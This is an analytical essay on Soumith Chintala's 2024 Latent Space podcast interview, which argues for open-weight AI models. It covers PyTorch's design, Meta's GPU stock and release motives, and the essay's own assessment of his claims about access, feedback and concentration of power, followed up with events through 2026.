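# Soumith Chintala's 2024 Latent Space interview on open-source AI and trust

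## The interview, its setting and its reception

On 6 March 2024 the podcast *Latent Space* published *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, an interview with Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta and co-creator of PyTorch, the software framework in which developers write and train much of the world's AI. Most of the interview is about how PyTorch compares with its rivals, how Meta allocates its chips, and what people get wrong about synthetic data. Chintala spent a little under twenty of the eighty minutes making the case for AI models that anyone can download. He argued that these models spread opportunity to people who can't afford the alternatives and keep power from concentrating in two or three companies. He also thought they would fall behind unless someone found a way to pool users' judgements of the models' answers.

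### Weights, frameworks and chips

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of numbers, often billions, called weights or parameters. The weights start out close to random. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The model's abilities are stored in these weights, so anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, or train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), without asking the developer's permission.

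A company with a closed model keeps the file of weights to itself and lets people use the model only through its own product or a paid interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run. Open source in the strict sense also requires the freedom to use, study, change and share the model, and most people think this takes more than the weights. *AI in the Open*, a set of slides on the subject, compares a model to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person cannot read, and adds that developers usually withhold the code and data used to build it. Meta's Llama 2, the best-known downloadable model at the time of the interview, was open-weight but not strictly open source, because its licence carried conditions and Meta did not release the training data.

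Chintala knew that open weights differ from open source, but he set the distinction aside. He said of model weights that "no one even knows what source means for these things", and he asked listeners to hear "open" whenever he said "open source". His argument about language models therefore concerns open weights. PyTorch, by contrast, is ordinary software whose source code anyone can read and change.

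A framework like PyTorch saves programmers from writing the mathematics of a neural network by hand. It offers ready-made operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and works out how each weight should change during training. The calculations mostly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed for drawing images, which can do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes many GPUs. According to the hosts' introduction to the episode, the initial training of the Llama 2 family took 3,311,616 GPU-hours, or about 378 years on a single chip. Hobbyists can fine-tune a model of that size, but they depend on a rich company to make it and give it away.

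### The guest and the hosts

Chintala grew up in Hyderabad, studied at the Vellore Institute of Technology in southern India, and took a master's degree in computer science at New York University. According to AI Engineer's *Soumith Chintala*, he worked there on spotting pedestrians and reading printed characters in the laboratory of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He then built machine-learning systems for mobile phones at MuseAmi, and in 2014 joined Facebook's AI research group, where his work led to PyTorch. He had already contributed to an older framework, Torch-7, which used the little-known language Lua. PyTorch was built around Python, and made models easier to inspect and modify with little loss of speed. He led the project for about eight years, and co-wrote two influential papers on generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for making artificial images.

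At the time of the interview, the hosts described Chintala as Meta's engineering lead for AI infrastructure, PyTorch and generative AI. He was not a neutral observer of Meta's policy of releasing models. He said he had little to do with the first Llama but had helped the Llama 2 team with its infrastructure. His attachment to openness is older than the job. He called himself "irrationally interested in open source" and traced this to his youth in India, where he went without internet for a while and had only a slow mobile connection in college. He said that as knowledge became less centralised, he could learn faster and for free, and he thought this was a strong reason he had ended up where he was. His story sounds sincere and explains his commitment well, but it is weaker evidence about what open models do for students in general, because he is one of the people who succeeded.

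The hosts, who go by Alessio and swyx on air, are Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture capital firm Decibel, and Shawn Wang, the founder of Smol AI (Lawfare, *Can China Fast Follow on AI Forever*). The show's standing description calls it a podcast "by and for AI Engineers" (swyx and Alessio, 2023, *Latent Space*), meaning software developers who build products on top of AI models, as distinct from the researchers who invent them. Revised versions of the description put its audience at over 2 million readers and listeners in 2024 and over 10 million in 2025 (the latter from My Podcast Data's *Latent Space*).

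The audience, people who build on AI models, shaped the conversation. They have to decide whether to pay per call for a closed model or download an open one, so openness is a practical question for them before it is a political one. They also know the jargon, and Chintala explains very little of it. The hosts wrote that he "needs no introduction in the ML world" and sent anyone who wanted the history of PyTorch to other podcasts. The interview was also friendly. Chintala had been one of the show's earliest supporters, and he was its first guest from Meta's AI work.

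### March 2024

By the time of the interview, Meta had been releasing language models for almost two years. OPT-175B came out in May 2022 with a logbook of its training, which recorded the problems along the way. Llama followed in February 2023, and Llama 2 that July in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the first Llama, had left to start the French company Mistral. Many people were waiting for Llama 3, and Alessio said he would try to fish for spoilers, but Chintala said only that "hopefully, it'll be awesome".

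Chintala said that AI grew steadily more open from 2010 to about 2017, as researchers pressed one another to publish their code so that others would adopt their methods. He said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind largely stopped releasing their work once language models became powerful. This is broadly accurate for the leading models, since nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-4. It slightly oversimplifies Google's position, because Google released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, in February 2024.

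That same month the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps to guarantee their safety before release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explained its terms in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a May 2024 article supporting the bill. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or that could be expected to perform about as well as such models. Developers would have to protect the model from theft during training, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance against certain dangerous abilities. Only severe abilities counted as dangerous, such as enabling weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

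People disagreed about how the bill would affect models that anyone could download. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that it would in effect outlaw new open source models. Mowshowitz denied this. He said that no existing open model was near the threshold, and that only Meta's planned 400-billion-parameter Llama 3 might reach it. He added that people who modified someone else's model would have no duties under the bill, because those stayed with the original developer, and that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled. He conceded that the rule for modified models was flawed, because someone could train a weak open model heavily and end up with a strong one while the original developer remained responsible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

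None of this comes up in the interview. The omission is less odd given that the bill attracted little attention until a burst of objections in the spring, weeks after the episode appeared. Still, Chintala was arguing for open models in general rather than responding to a particular law, and he never had to say which duties, if any, a company should meet before it publishes a very capable model's weights.

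### The conversation and its title

The interview opens with luck and motivation. Chintala says he first wanted to make visual effects for a living but was very bad at it. Alessio then asks about tinygrad, a rival framework that its author, George Hotz, had boasted was far simpler than PyTorch. The next half hour covers engineering topics: the Mojo programming language, Apple's MLX framework, start-ups founded by former PyTorch colleagues, a dispute over how the company Anyscale had compared the speed of competing services, and the uses of synthetic data (training material that programs or other models generate). At about thirty-six minutes they turn to Meta, its Llama models, its enormous stock of GPUs and the chip it was designing for itself. The discussion of open source starts at fifty minutes with Meta's reasons for giving models away, then moves to access, trust and the plan for collecting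 feedback. The last ten minutes cover home robots and Osmo, a company Chintala had invested in that wants to give computers a sense of smell.

Chintala speaks without interruption from the fifty-third minute to the sixty-fourth, and makes his whole argument about trust in that time. Alessio then asks whether pooled feedback would bring open models closer to human-level general intelligence or just make them more useful, and swyx mentions projects that already gather people's ratings. Neither host takes up the claim about trust, which is central to the episode, so Chintala has no occasion to refine it.

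The headline "Open Source AI is AI we can Trust" is the hosts' wording, and Chintala does not say it anywhere in the published transcript. He says that closed source means a centralisation of power, which is "really hard to trust". The hosts' claim goes further, since one can distrust a few powerful companies without concluding that the models anyone can download deserve trust. A reader who starts from the headline may expect an argument that Chintala did not quite make.

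In a smaller change, the hosts' introduction quotes Chintala as saying that "human aligned AI" needs feedback from all humans, where the transcript has "human aligned stuff". In AI research, alignment is a technical term for making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, so the edited version sounds much more like a claim about that problem. The transcript is the better guide to his wording, though it also contains errors, such as "nose research" for Nous Research, a group that makes AI models.

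The podcast version of Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust* lasts 80 minutes, and the YouTube version lasts about 97, the last four of which are music. Both have the same twenty chapters in the same order, and the podcast seems to leave out mostly hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The editors cut the part on open source and feedback from a little over 22 minutes to just under 19, about the same proportion as the rest, so they are unlikely to have dropped a substantial piece of Chintala's case.

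### Reception

The warmest response on record came from the hosts, who wrote that they were "overjoyed to catch up with him" and closed their introduction by asking anyone working on open-source coordination to get in touch. They later used his name to promote the show, adding it to the notable interviews listed in the Apple Podcasts description, where it had not appeared in May 2024. Chintala lists the episode among his podcast appearances.

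The interview drew little public reaction. By mid-April 2024 the episode had 14 likes in Latent Space's archive, the median for the twelve posts since early February. Five of those posts had at least one comment, but this one had none, and its page still showed none in May 2026. Other sites reposted the episode, and automated services summarized it. Summify's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, for example, attributes to Chintala the view that open source is fundamental to fostering trust, which is closer to the hosts' headline than to his own words. There is no known news report on the interview, named critic or extended reply. The relevant objections to his arguments come from the wider dispute over open models.

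Chintala left Meta in November 2025 and became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, in January 2026, as New India Abroad (2026) reported. AI Engineer still listed him in that post in September 2026. Thinking Machines Lab had published its first open-weight model two months earlier, announcing it in *Inkling* (2026).

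## PyTorch, computing power and why companies give AI away

George Hotz had compared PyTorch to a CISC processor, which has a large set of complicated instructions, and his own tinygrad to a RISC processor, which has a small set of simple ones. The comparison made PyTorch sound bloated. In the Latent Space interview, Alessio relayed the claim that PyTorch had about 250 basic operations, or operators, and tinygrad had four. Chintala said PyTorch actually had about a thousand, in some 190,000 lines of code. Tinygrad had started with a self-imposed limit of a thousand lines and had grown to about five thousand.

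Chintala didn't defend all 190,000. He said the team would look for a vastly simpler design if it had to write PyTorch again, and that some of the complexity reflected the technology of the time. But he blamed much of it on the hardware. A processor keeps a little data in fast memory close to its arithmetic units and far more in slower memory further away. A GPU has several such levels, and beyond them are links to other GPUs and machines. The fastest way to run an operation depends on how the data fit into these levels, which varies with the chip and the shape of the input.

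Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations, because each entry of the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3 × 4,096², or 50 million, numbers, so it does about 2,700 operations for every number moved. Multiplying a single row of 4,096 numbers by one of those matrices takes only about 34 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, nearly 17 million numbers, so it does only about 2 operations per number.

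An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time of the interview, can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from its main memory. In the first case, therefore, arithmetic limits the speed, and good code keeps blocks of both matrices in fast memory and reuses them. In the second, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, and only reading the matrix faster helps. A chatbot's work resembles the first case when it processes a long prompt, and the second when it writes an answer for one user, one word piece at a time.

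PyTorch's developers deal with this by preparing hundreds of configurations for each operator, using templates to generate much of the code. The alternative is to search for the fastest code whenever a program uses a new shape, which keeps the framework small but makes the user wait. Chintala said nobody had found a mathematical shortcut that avoids both the hundreds of configurations and the wait. He thought that without a breakthrough, Hotz could succeed only by narrowing the problem, for instance to language models built like Llama.

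This seems right for researchers, who try new designs all day and would have to wait for each one to compile. It is less persuasive for a company that runs one model for months and only has to compile it once. PyTorch's own developers had already partly conceded this point by adding torch.compile, which makes users wait at first so that their models run faster afterward.

### Whose chips PyTorch supports

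Alessio called PyTorch the Switzerland of frameworks and asked why Meta hadn't built it to favour Meta's own hardware. Chintala answered that Meta sells neither chips nor cloud computing. It pays for PyTorch because a shared standard speeds up its own work, and the team supports whatever chips its users have. When the graphics chips in MacBooks became interesting, the team pressed Apple to assign engineers to support them and spent a good deal of Meta-funded time on the work too. He said the team did not want to play kingmaker. But the policy still helps Nvidia more than a newcomer with no users, because people buy chips that already work well with PyTorch.

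He judged other people's software in the same practical way. PyTorch relies on Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU code, and he said the team had never discussed building a rival, only whether Triton was easy to install and worked smoothly. Mojo, a language from the company Modular that extends Python, fit PyTorch less well. Its selling point is speed for code that people write from scratch, whereas PyTorch users express their ideas through the library's thousand operators. He could imagine PyTorch using Mojo for an occasional custom piece, but thought that adopting it fully would mean replacing PyTorch.

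Chintala saw two possible futures for MLX, Apple's framework for its own chips. It could stay on Apple machines, where it would have a small market and probably do well. Or it could expand to servers, where its developers would face all the complexity that PyTorch's had, build something similar, and struggle to give anyone a reason to switch. MLX did gain an Nvidia version in 2025, but the clearest evidence from 2026 fits the first future. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends MLX for running the 816-billion-parameter model on two linked Mac Studio desktops, and PyTorch for training it further.

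Calling the Apple market "small" may have understated it. Each of those desktops has up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics chip can use, so two can hold the whole model. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each word piece. At one byte per parameter, a chip that reads 1.2 terabytes a second can read them in about 35 milliseconds, which would allow up to 28 word pieces a second.

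PyTorch's neutrality no longer depends only on Meta's goodwill. In 2022 Meta handed the project to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, with Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joining Meta on the board. According to Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026), PyTorch's foundation now looks after six projects, including vLLM, which runs finished models for users, and Ray, which spreads work across many machines. In the third quarter of 2026, PyTorch's developers put out three releases and added early support for Nvidia's Rubin chips, experimental packages for AMD's chips and updates for Intel's. There is no good figure for PyTorch's share of users, but Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenNYC* (2024), an account of a talk with Chintala three months after the podcast, credited it with powering most of the world's AI research and products.

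### Meta's 600,000 chips

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and the equivalent of 600,000 counting its other chips. The transcript has Chintala saying 250,000 instead of 350,000, which must be a slip or a mishearing. Chintala confirmed that the 600,000 covered all of Meta, including the chips that serve Facebook and Instagram. It was not the size of a training run, though Alessio had heard venture capitalists say that Meta trained Llama 3 on all 600,000.

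The hosts worked out that Meta could retrain Llama 2 in 20 minutes by pointing every chip at the job. They took the original training as three weeks, or 504 hours, on 2,048 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together these could do 639 petaflops, a petaflop being 10¹⁵ operations a second. They put Meta's whole stock at 1,200,000 petaflops, which gives

639 × 504 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes.

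Two inputs are wrong. The total implies 2 petaflops per chip, but an H100 reaches that speed only when half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. For ordinary training the peak is about 1 petaflop, and the A100 figure already uses the ordinary peak. Correcting this doubles the answer to about 33 minutes. The hosts also counted about a million GPU-hours of training, but the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million. Their 2,048 chips and three weeks match what Meta reported for the largest model of the first Llama family, so they may have confused the two families. With both corrections, the answer is about an hour and three quarters.

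No company could come near that in practice, and the hosts acknowledged that they were imagining "a magical world with no overhead". Training is sequential, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the previous one. Meta trained each Llama 2 model in about 500,000 steps of 4 million word pieces. To finish in 16 minutes, it would have to complete a step every two thousandths of a second, giving each chip about seven word pieces and combining the results from all 600,000 chips at each step.

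The overhead of combining results helps explain why Chintala thought Nvidia's real advantage was the connection between its chips. He said that AMD's GPUs were "pretty good", but that nobody else sold anything with the bandwidth and short delays of Nvidia's NVLink. Google's TPU chips also had good connections, but customers could only use them through Google. His opinion of AMD has held up. Simpson reports that AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B300, chip for chip, at serving the Chinese model Kimi K3. But serving a model demands much less of the connections than training one across thousands of chips, so the result is weak evidence about Nvidia's lead in training.

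The hosts made a bigger mistake about OPT-175B, which they said had needed only 16 of Nvidia's V100 chips. According to the model's paper, it was trained on 992 A100s. Sixteen V100s have enough memory to run the model, which is probably where the number comes from, but even at their theoretical peak they would have taken about three years to train it.

Alessio noticed that the larger Llama 2 models were still improving when Meta stopped training them, and asked whether it had run out of chips. Chintala said that "time is the biggest bottleneck", because at some point a team gains more by starting the next model, with new or cleaner data, than by continuing to train the current one, much as a phone maker has to move on to the next phone. A few minutes later he said he had never heard an AI company say it had enough computing power. This is compatible with his earlier answer because companies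 plan their models around the chips they have. Meta could have trained Llama 2 for longer and still have found a use for twice as many chips. Swyx offered one exception, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who had plenty of donated computing time but had decided to stop making large models. Chintala thought this was smart, since so many others were chasing the same ideas.

Meta was also designing its own chip, MTIA. A GPU has to suit many customers, so it uses more power than necessary on any particular job. A company can save that power with a specialised chip, but only if it has an enormous amount of one kind of work and is confident the work won't change much before the chip is ready. Few companies besides the very largest meet both conditions, which gives them a further cost advantage in running AI at scale.

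### The laundromat

Developers who can't run a large open-weight model can pay another firm to run it for them. Chintala expected these firms to make very little money, and compared the business to a laundromat. They all run similar models on the same few kinds of chips, and so many people are working on this narrow problem that a firm that finds a way to run models faster leads for only a month or two, even if the method stays secret. Former PyTorch colleagues had founded two of the firms, Fireworks and Lepton, but he said that as a customer he would judge a service by its speed and reliability, not by who built it. He had criticised Anyscale's comparison of the services for reporting only response times, when customers also need to know what a million requests a month would cost and how well the service performs at different hours.

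Recent evidence supports him on how fast the tricks spread. In the three weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the developers of vLLM, which is free to use, made it handle 5.3 times as much work on one test. According to Simpson, they also came within 6% of the speed at which DeepSeek's own software generates text. Meta named seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so customers can shop around for the same model. None of this shows what the firms earn, but they seem unlikely to be able to charge much above cost for long.

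That is good for customers, but if companies barely profit from serving an open-weight model, the money to train the next one has to come from somewhere else.

### Volunteers and donors

Chintala distinguished two kinds of open source. In the first, people build something on nights and weekends, release it, and gather a community around it, as happened with the Linux operating system kernel. This works well where companies have left a gap because they see no money in it. In the second, a large company does work that volunteers could not afford and gives away the result "for some benefits of some kind" that are less tangible than revenue. He put Meta's funding of PyTorch in the second group, along with Llama and Segment Anything, a model that picks out objects in images.

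They are less distinct than he made them sound, since companies now pay most of the people who work on Linux. He also grouped PyTorch with Llama, but PyTorch depends less on Meta. Other companies and volunteers could carry on from the existing code if Meta stopped paying for PyTorch, whereas if it stopped releasing models, people would keep the old ones but need another rich donor for a successor. The future of open-weight models therefore depends heavily on the donors' motives.

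Chintala said Meta's reasons for giving AI away went back to the founding of FAIR, its AI research laboratory. Meta made its money from products such as Facebook, and the limits of AI were holding those products back, for instance in content moderation. Progress by anyone in the field would help, so Meta didn't need to own the ideas. Publishing its work sped up that progress and cost it no sales. He said this was still largely true of Llama, though the argument had become "a bit more nuanced", but he didn't explain how. At the Lightspeed event that June he made the same argument: "If it helps the world, it probably helps us."

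The argument makes sense for a company that uses AI but doesn't sell it. It gets weaker if the company starts charging for its models, or if rivals can use those models to improve competing products. It also depends on other people publishing their improvements, because Meta gains much less from progress that stays inside OpenAI or Google. Training a leading model had also become expensive, costing hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-2024. Chintala accepted that AI was a "capital game" but doubted it would stay one forever.

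### What Meta and Thinking Machines have released since

Meta released Llama 4's weights in April 2025, then rebuilt its AI work almost from scratch. The first result, Muse Spark, was released as a closed model in April 2026. It ran in Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could build on it. Fortune (2026) called this approach even more proprietary than that of its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and in August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a PC with one GPU. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell what they download.

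Two releases in October best show Meta's current policy. On the 12th the company launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) directs customers to the company's developer interface and coding product, and offers the Full version to subscribers. On the 15th Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Meta had promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, but by the time it released an open Muse Spark it was already selling more capable models.

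So the motive Chintala described has survived only in part. Meta still gives away very large models, but it also sells AI now, and keeping its best work to itself has a commercial value that it lacked in 2024. Meta's public reasons for openness have changed too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg argued in a 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America's open models should be the best in the world. Nolan adds that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Meta may stop giving its models away once it catches up, since a company loses less by sharing them when it is behind.

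Chintala's new employer gives models away for a different commercial reason. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 under an Apache 2.0 licence, a choice welcomed by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Thinking Machines said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presented it as a good starting point for customisation. Few people can run it at home. It needs 2 terabytes of memory, or 600 gigabytes when compressed, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), and even the compressed version takes four Nvidia B300 chips. Cruder compression shrinks it much further but makes it less accurate.

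Thinking Machines earns its revenue from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater (Fortune, 2026). It does not plan to make money from Inkling itself, but a free model that is easy to adapt gives people a reason to pay for Tinker. Releasing Inkling therefore supports a product directly, whereas Meta hoped to benefit from progress in the whole field. This motive is probably more reliable than Meta's as long as Tinker sells, but it doesn't commit the company to opening everything. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that later models need not be open. Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Axios suggests that she may again decide case by case.

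## Why open models would be easier to trust

Chintala thought openly released models were good for the world, whatever a company's reasons for releasing them. He gave several arguments for this, some stronger than others.

### A student in India

Chintala kept returning to "a student in India with no money". Closed models cost money once someone uses them heavily, and for this student that "makes it a non-starter". A free download removes both the price and the need to ask anyone's permission. Alessio had opened the topic with Chintala's tweet that one company's closed effort "rate limits against people's imaginations and needs". A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a customer can send in a given time. A generous reading is that he also meant that a company develops the uses it thinks of, while people who have the weights can try their own.

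Chintala said the student wouldn't care about the licence or even understand it. That is true while the student is learning and tinkering, but not if they start a business and investors or customers ask what the licence allows.

The student's position has changed since 2024. Closed companies offer free versions of their chatbots, which let the student use a strong model but not fine-tune it or build a service on it. The best open models have become too large for personal computers. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. Its licence is also restrictive, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes.

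Students can run much smaller models, and people download these in large numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists the most popular models created in the year to August 2025. The top ten include compressed versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with half a billion, and either would fit on a phone. Models made by Indian developers drew 3.4% of that year's downloads, compared with 0.9% over the whole period since 2020. This is encouraging but weak evidence for Chintala's argument, because single accounts on the site have shares that large, so a few prolific developers could explain the rise.

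### Feedback from all humans

Chintala next argued that AI can't be aligned with humans in general unless humans in general give feedback on it, which they can't do without access to it. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A model trained on people's judgements learns the preferences of whoever supplied them, so if only customers in rich countries supply them, everyone else gets a model that reflects those customers' preferences.

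People can have access to a model without open weights, and releasing the weights doesn't by itself produce feedback, because someone who runs a model privately sends nothing back to its developer. A free closed chatbot with a rating button, available in every language, would do more to provide the access and feedback this argument depends on than an open model without a rating button. Chintala recognized this problem, which is why he wanted a central store of feedback.

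Open weights have one advantage that Chintala mentioned only in passing. Pooling everyone's feedback into one model produces a compromise, whereas people who can modify a model don't have to agree with each other. He was pleased that people used open models in ways that "Silicon Valley left-wing tropes" wouldn't allow, and said some of those uses were good and some bad. Artzi (2026) similarly argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that a variety of models may keep people from sliding into a single way of thinking. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind and whose research depends on open models. The argument for variety is better than the one about universal feedback, though open weights give the same freedom to people whose preferences are dangerous.

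### Science in a bubble

Chintala also worried that scientists who work in isolation form a bubble in which "people believe their own bullshit". He had seen something similar when he visited Silicon Valley from New York and his friends talked about Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures built around a star to capture its energy), which most of the world neither knows nor cares about. People who make big decisions inside such a bubble will probably make some bad ones. He said that distributing models widely gives "a certain kind of non-falsifiability", but he must have meant falsifiability, since the benefit is that outsiders can test a laboratory's claims and disprove the false ones.

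He gave two examples of what openness had produced. One was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a small correction, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the correction contains only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 256 times fewer.

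Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft developed LoRA mainly for GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model with 175 billion parameters, and not, as Chintala thought, because people needed to fine-tune open models. They published it in June 2021, twenty months before the first Llama. A company that wanted a customised GPT-3 for each of many tasks had to store about 350 gigabytes per copy, and LoRA cut this to about 35 megabytes per task. The team also tested LoRA on smaller models that anyone could download, and hobbyists later made it ubiquitous. The example therefore supports the case for publishing research, but it also shows that people working on a closed model sometimes publish.

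His other example, DPO (direct preference optimisation), holds up well. Developers used to train a chatbot on people's preferences in two stages. They trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjusted the chatbot by trial and error to score well with it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2023 that one stage was enough. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO minimises

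−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against its probability under the starting model. Open weights made this academic work possible, since the Stanford team used downloadable models of up to 6 billion parameters. The team also used preference data that Anthropic had published, and used GPT-4 to judge some of the results.

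Chintala conceded that closed laboratories might already have had both methods internally, but said this would not have advanced humanity. That seems right. But many makers of open models now share little besides the weights, which let outsiders test a model but not learn how to make it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

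### Two or three providers

The argument most relevant to the episode's title is about power. If two or three companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and on what terms. Customers can't inspect the models or take them elsewhere, so they have to rely on the companies' goodwill, which Chintala thought nobody should have to do.

An example came two years later, on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier, and another model, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, Anthropic had no practical way to apply a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. A paying student in India would have lost access along with everyone else. Because the decision came from a government rather than a company,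 it strengthens the case for people outside the United States to keep their own copy of a model.

Whether open models have spread power is harder to say. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022, and the top hundred developers had over 90%. To track later changes, the researchers counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old ones, and credited downloads of adapted models to the original model's developer. By that measure, developers outside the top twenty increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than half. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025 as people adopted models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, with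 most of the rest going to unaffiliated users and international online groups.

This is good news for Chintala, but it doesn't quite test his claim. Downloads don't measure use, since a downloaded model may serve a million people or never be run. The study also compares open models only with each other, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost any power to them. Many downloads are of image generators and other specialised models that don't compete with a leading chatbot.

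A more serious objection is that computing power, unlike weights, can't be copied. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Some makers of open models may have cut training costs through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. If such accusations are true, Artzi writes, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". They would then depend on the companies they were supposed to help people escape.

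Users may also trade dependence on American companies for dependence on the Chinese government. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a Europe that adopts Chinese open models uncritically would be swapping one dependency for another. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through an online interface. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered to release models openly for use overseas. Beijing therefore seems to want to control releases rather than end them. A government that can approve releases can also refuse them, though it can't do anything about the files people already have.

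### What openness lets people trust

People can't inspect a model's weights by reading them, as they can with source code. Researchers who have the weights can run experiments that aren't possible through a paid interface, such as measuring what happens inside the model as it answers. These experiments take expertise and give only partial answers, and ordinary users learn little from them unless they trust the researchers.

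Control over one's own copy is a more solid benefit. The model won't change unless the user changes it, its maker can't read the user's prompts, and a hospital that has tested one version can keep using it for years. Users also don't depend on a particular provider, though this lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing good open models. These benefits don't ensure that a model's answers are true or fair.

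These are all reasons for a user to trust a model, but the people around the user have to trust everyone who downloads it.

### What nobody can take back

A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, ban an account, or fix a fault for all its customers at once. It gives up these powers over any model whose weights it publishes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than America's, whether or not they published it. His second worry was the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open weights could add to that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts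 led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same problems with published weights, but also describes real benefits of open models for people with fewer resources.

Chintala did not explain in the interview why open models would be easier to trust. He instead offered a theory, which he admitted might be "a little controversial", about why people favor open or closed AI. He said people who grew up in a society they trusted tend to take the closed side, while people who grew up assuming their government was corrupt tend to take the open side. He said he was "definitely" on the open side.

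Even if Chintala is right that upbringing shapes people's beliefs about open models, that doesn't show whether the beliefs are correct. Someone may worry about published weights because she grew up in a well-run country, but it is still impossible to recall them. Equally, Chintala's childhood may explain his distrust of central power without making that distrust a mistake. It is more useful to treat upbringing as experience. People who have lived under corrupt officials may understand dangers in the abuse of power that others underestimate. That should affect how much weight their fear of centralisation gets, but it doesn't affect how much damage a criminal could do with a downloaded model.

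The theory is a guess, and Chintala cited no survey to support it. General polls about trust in government or enthusiasm for AI couldn't settle it, because it links a person's childhood to their own view on releasing models. Testing it properly would mean asking people in many countries about both and accounting for where they work.

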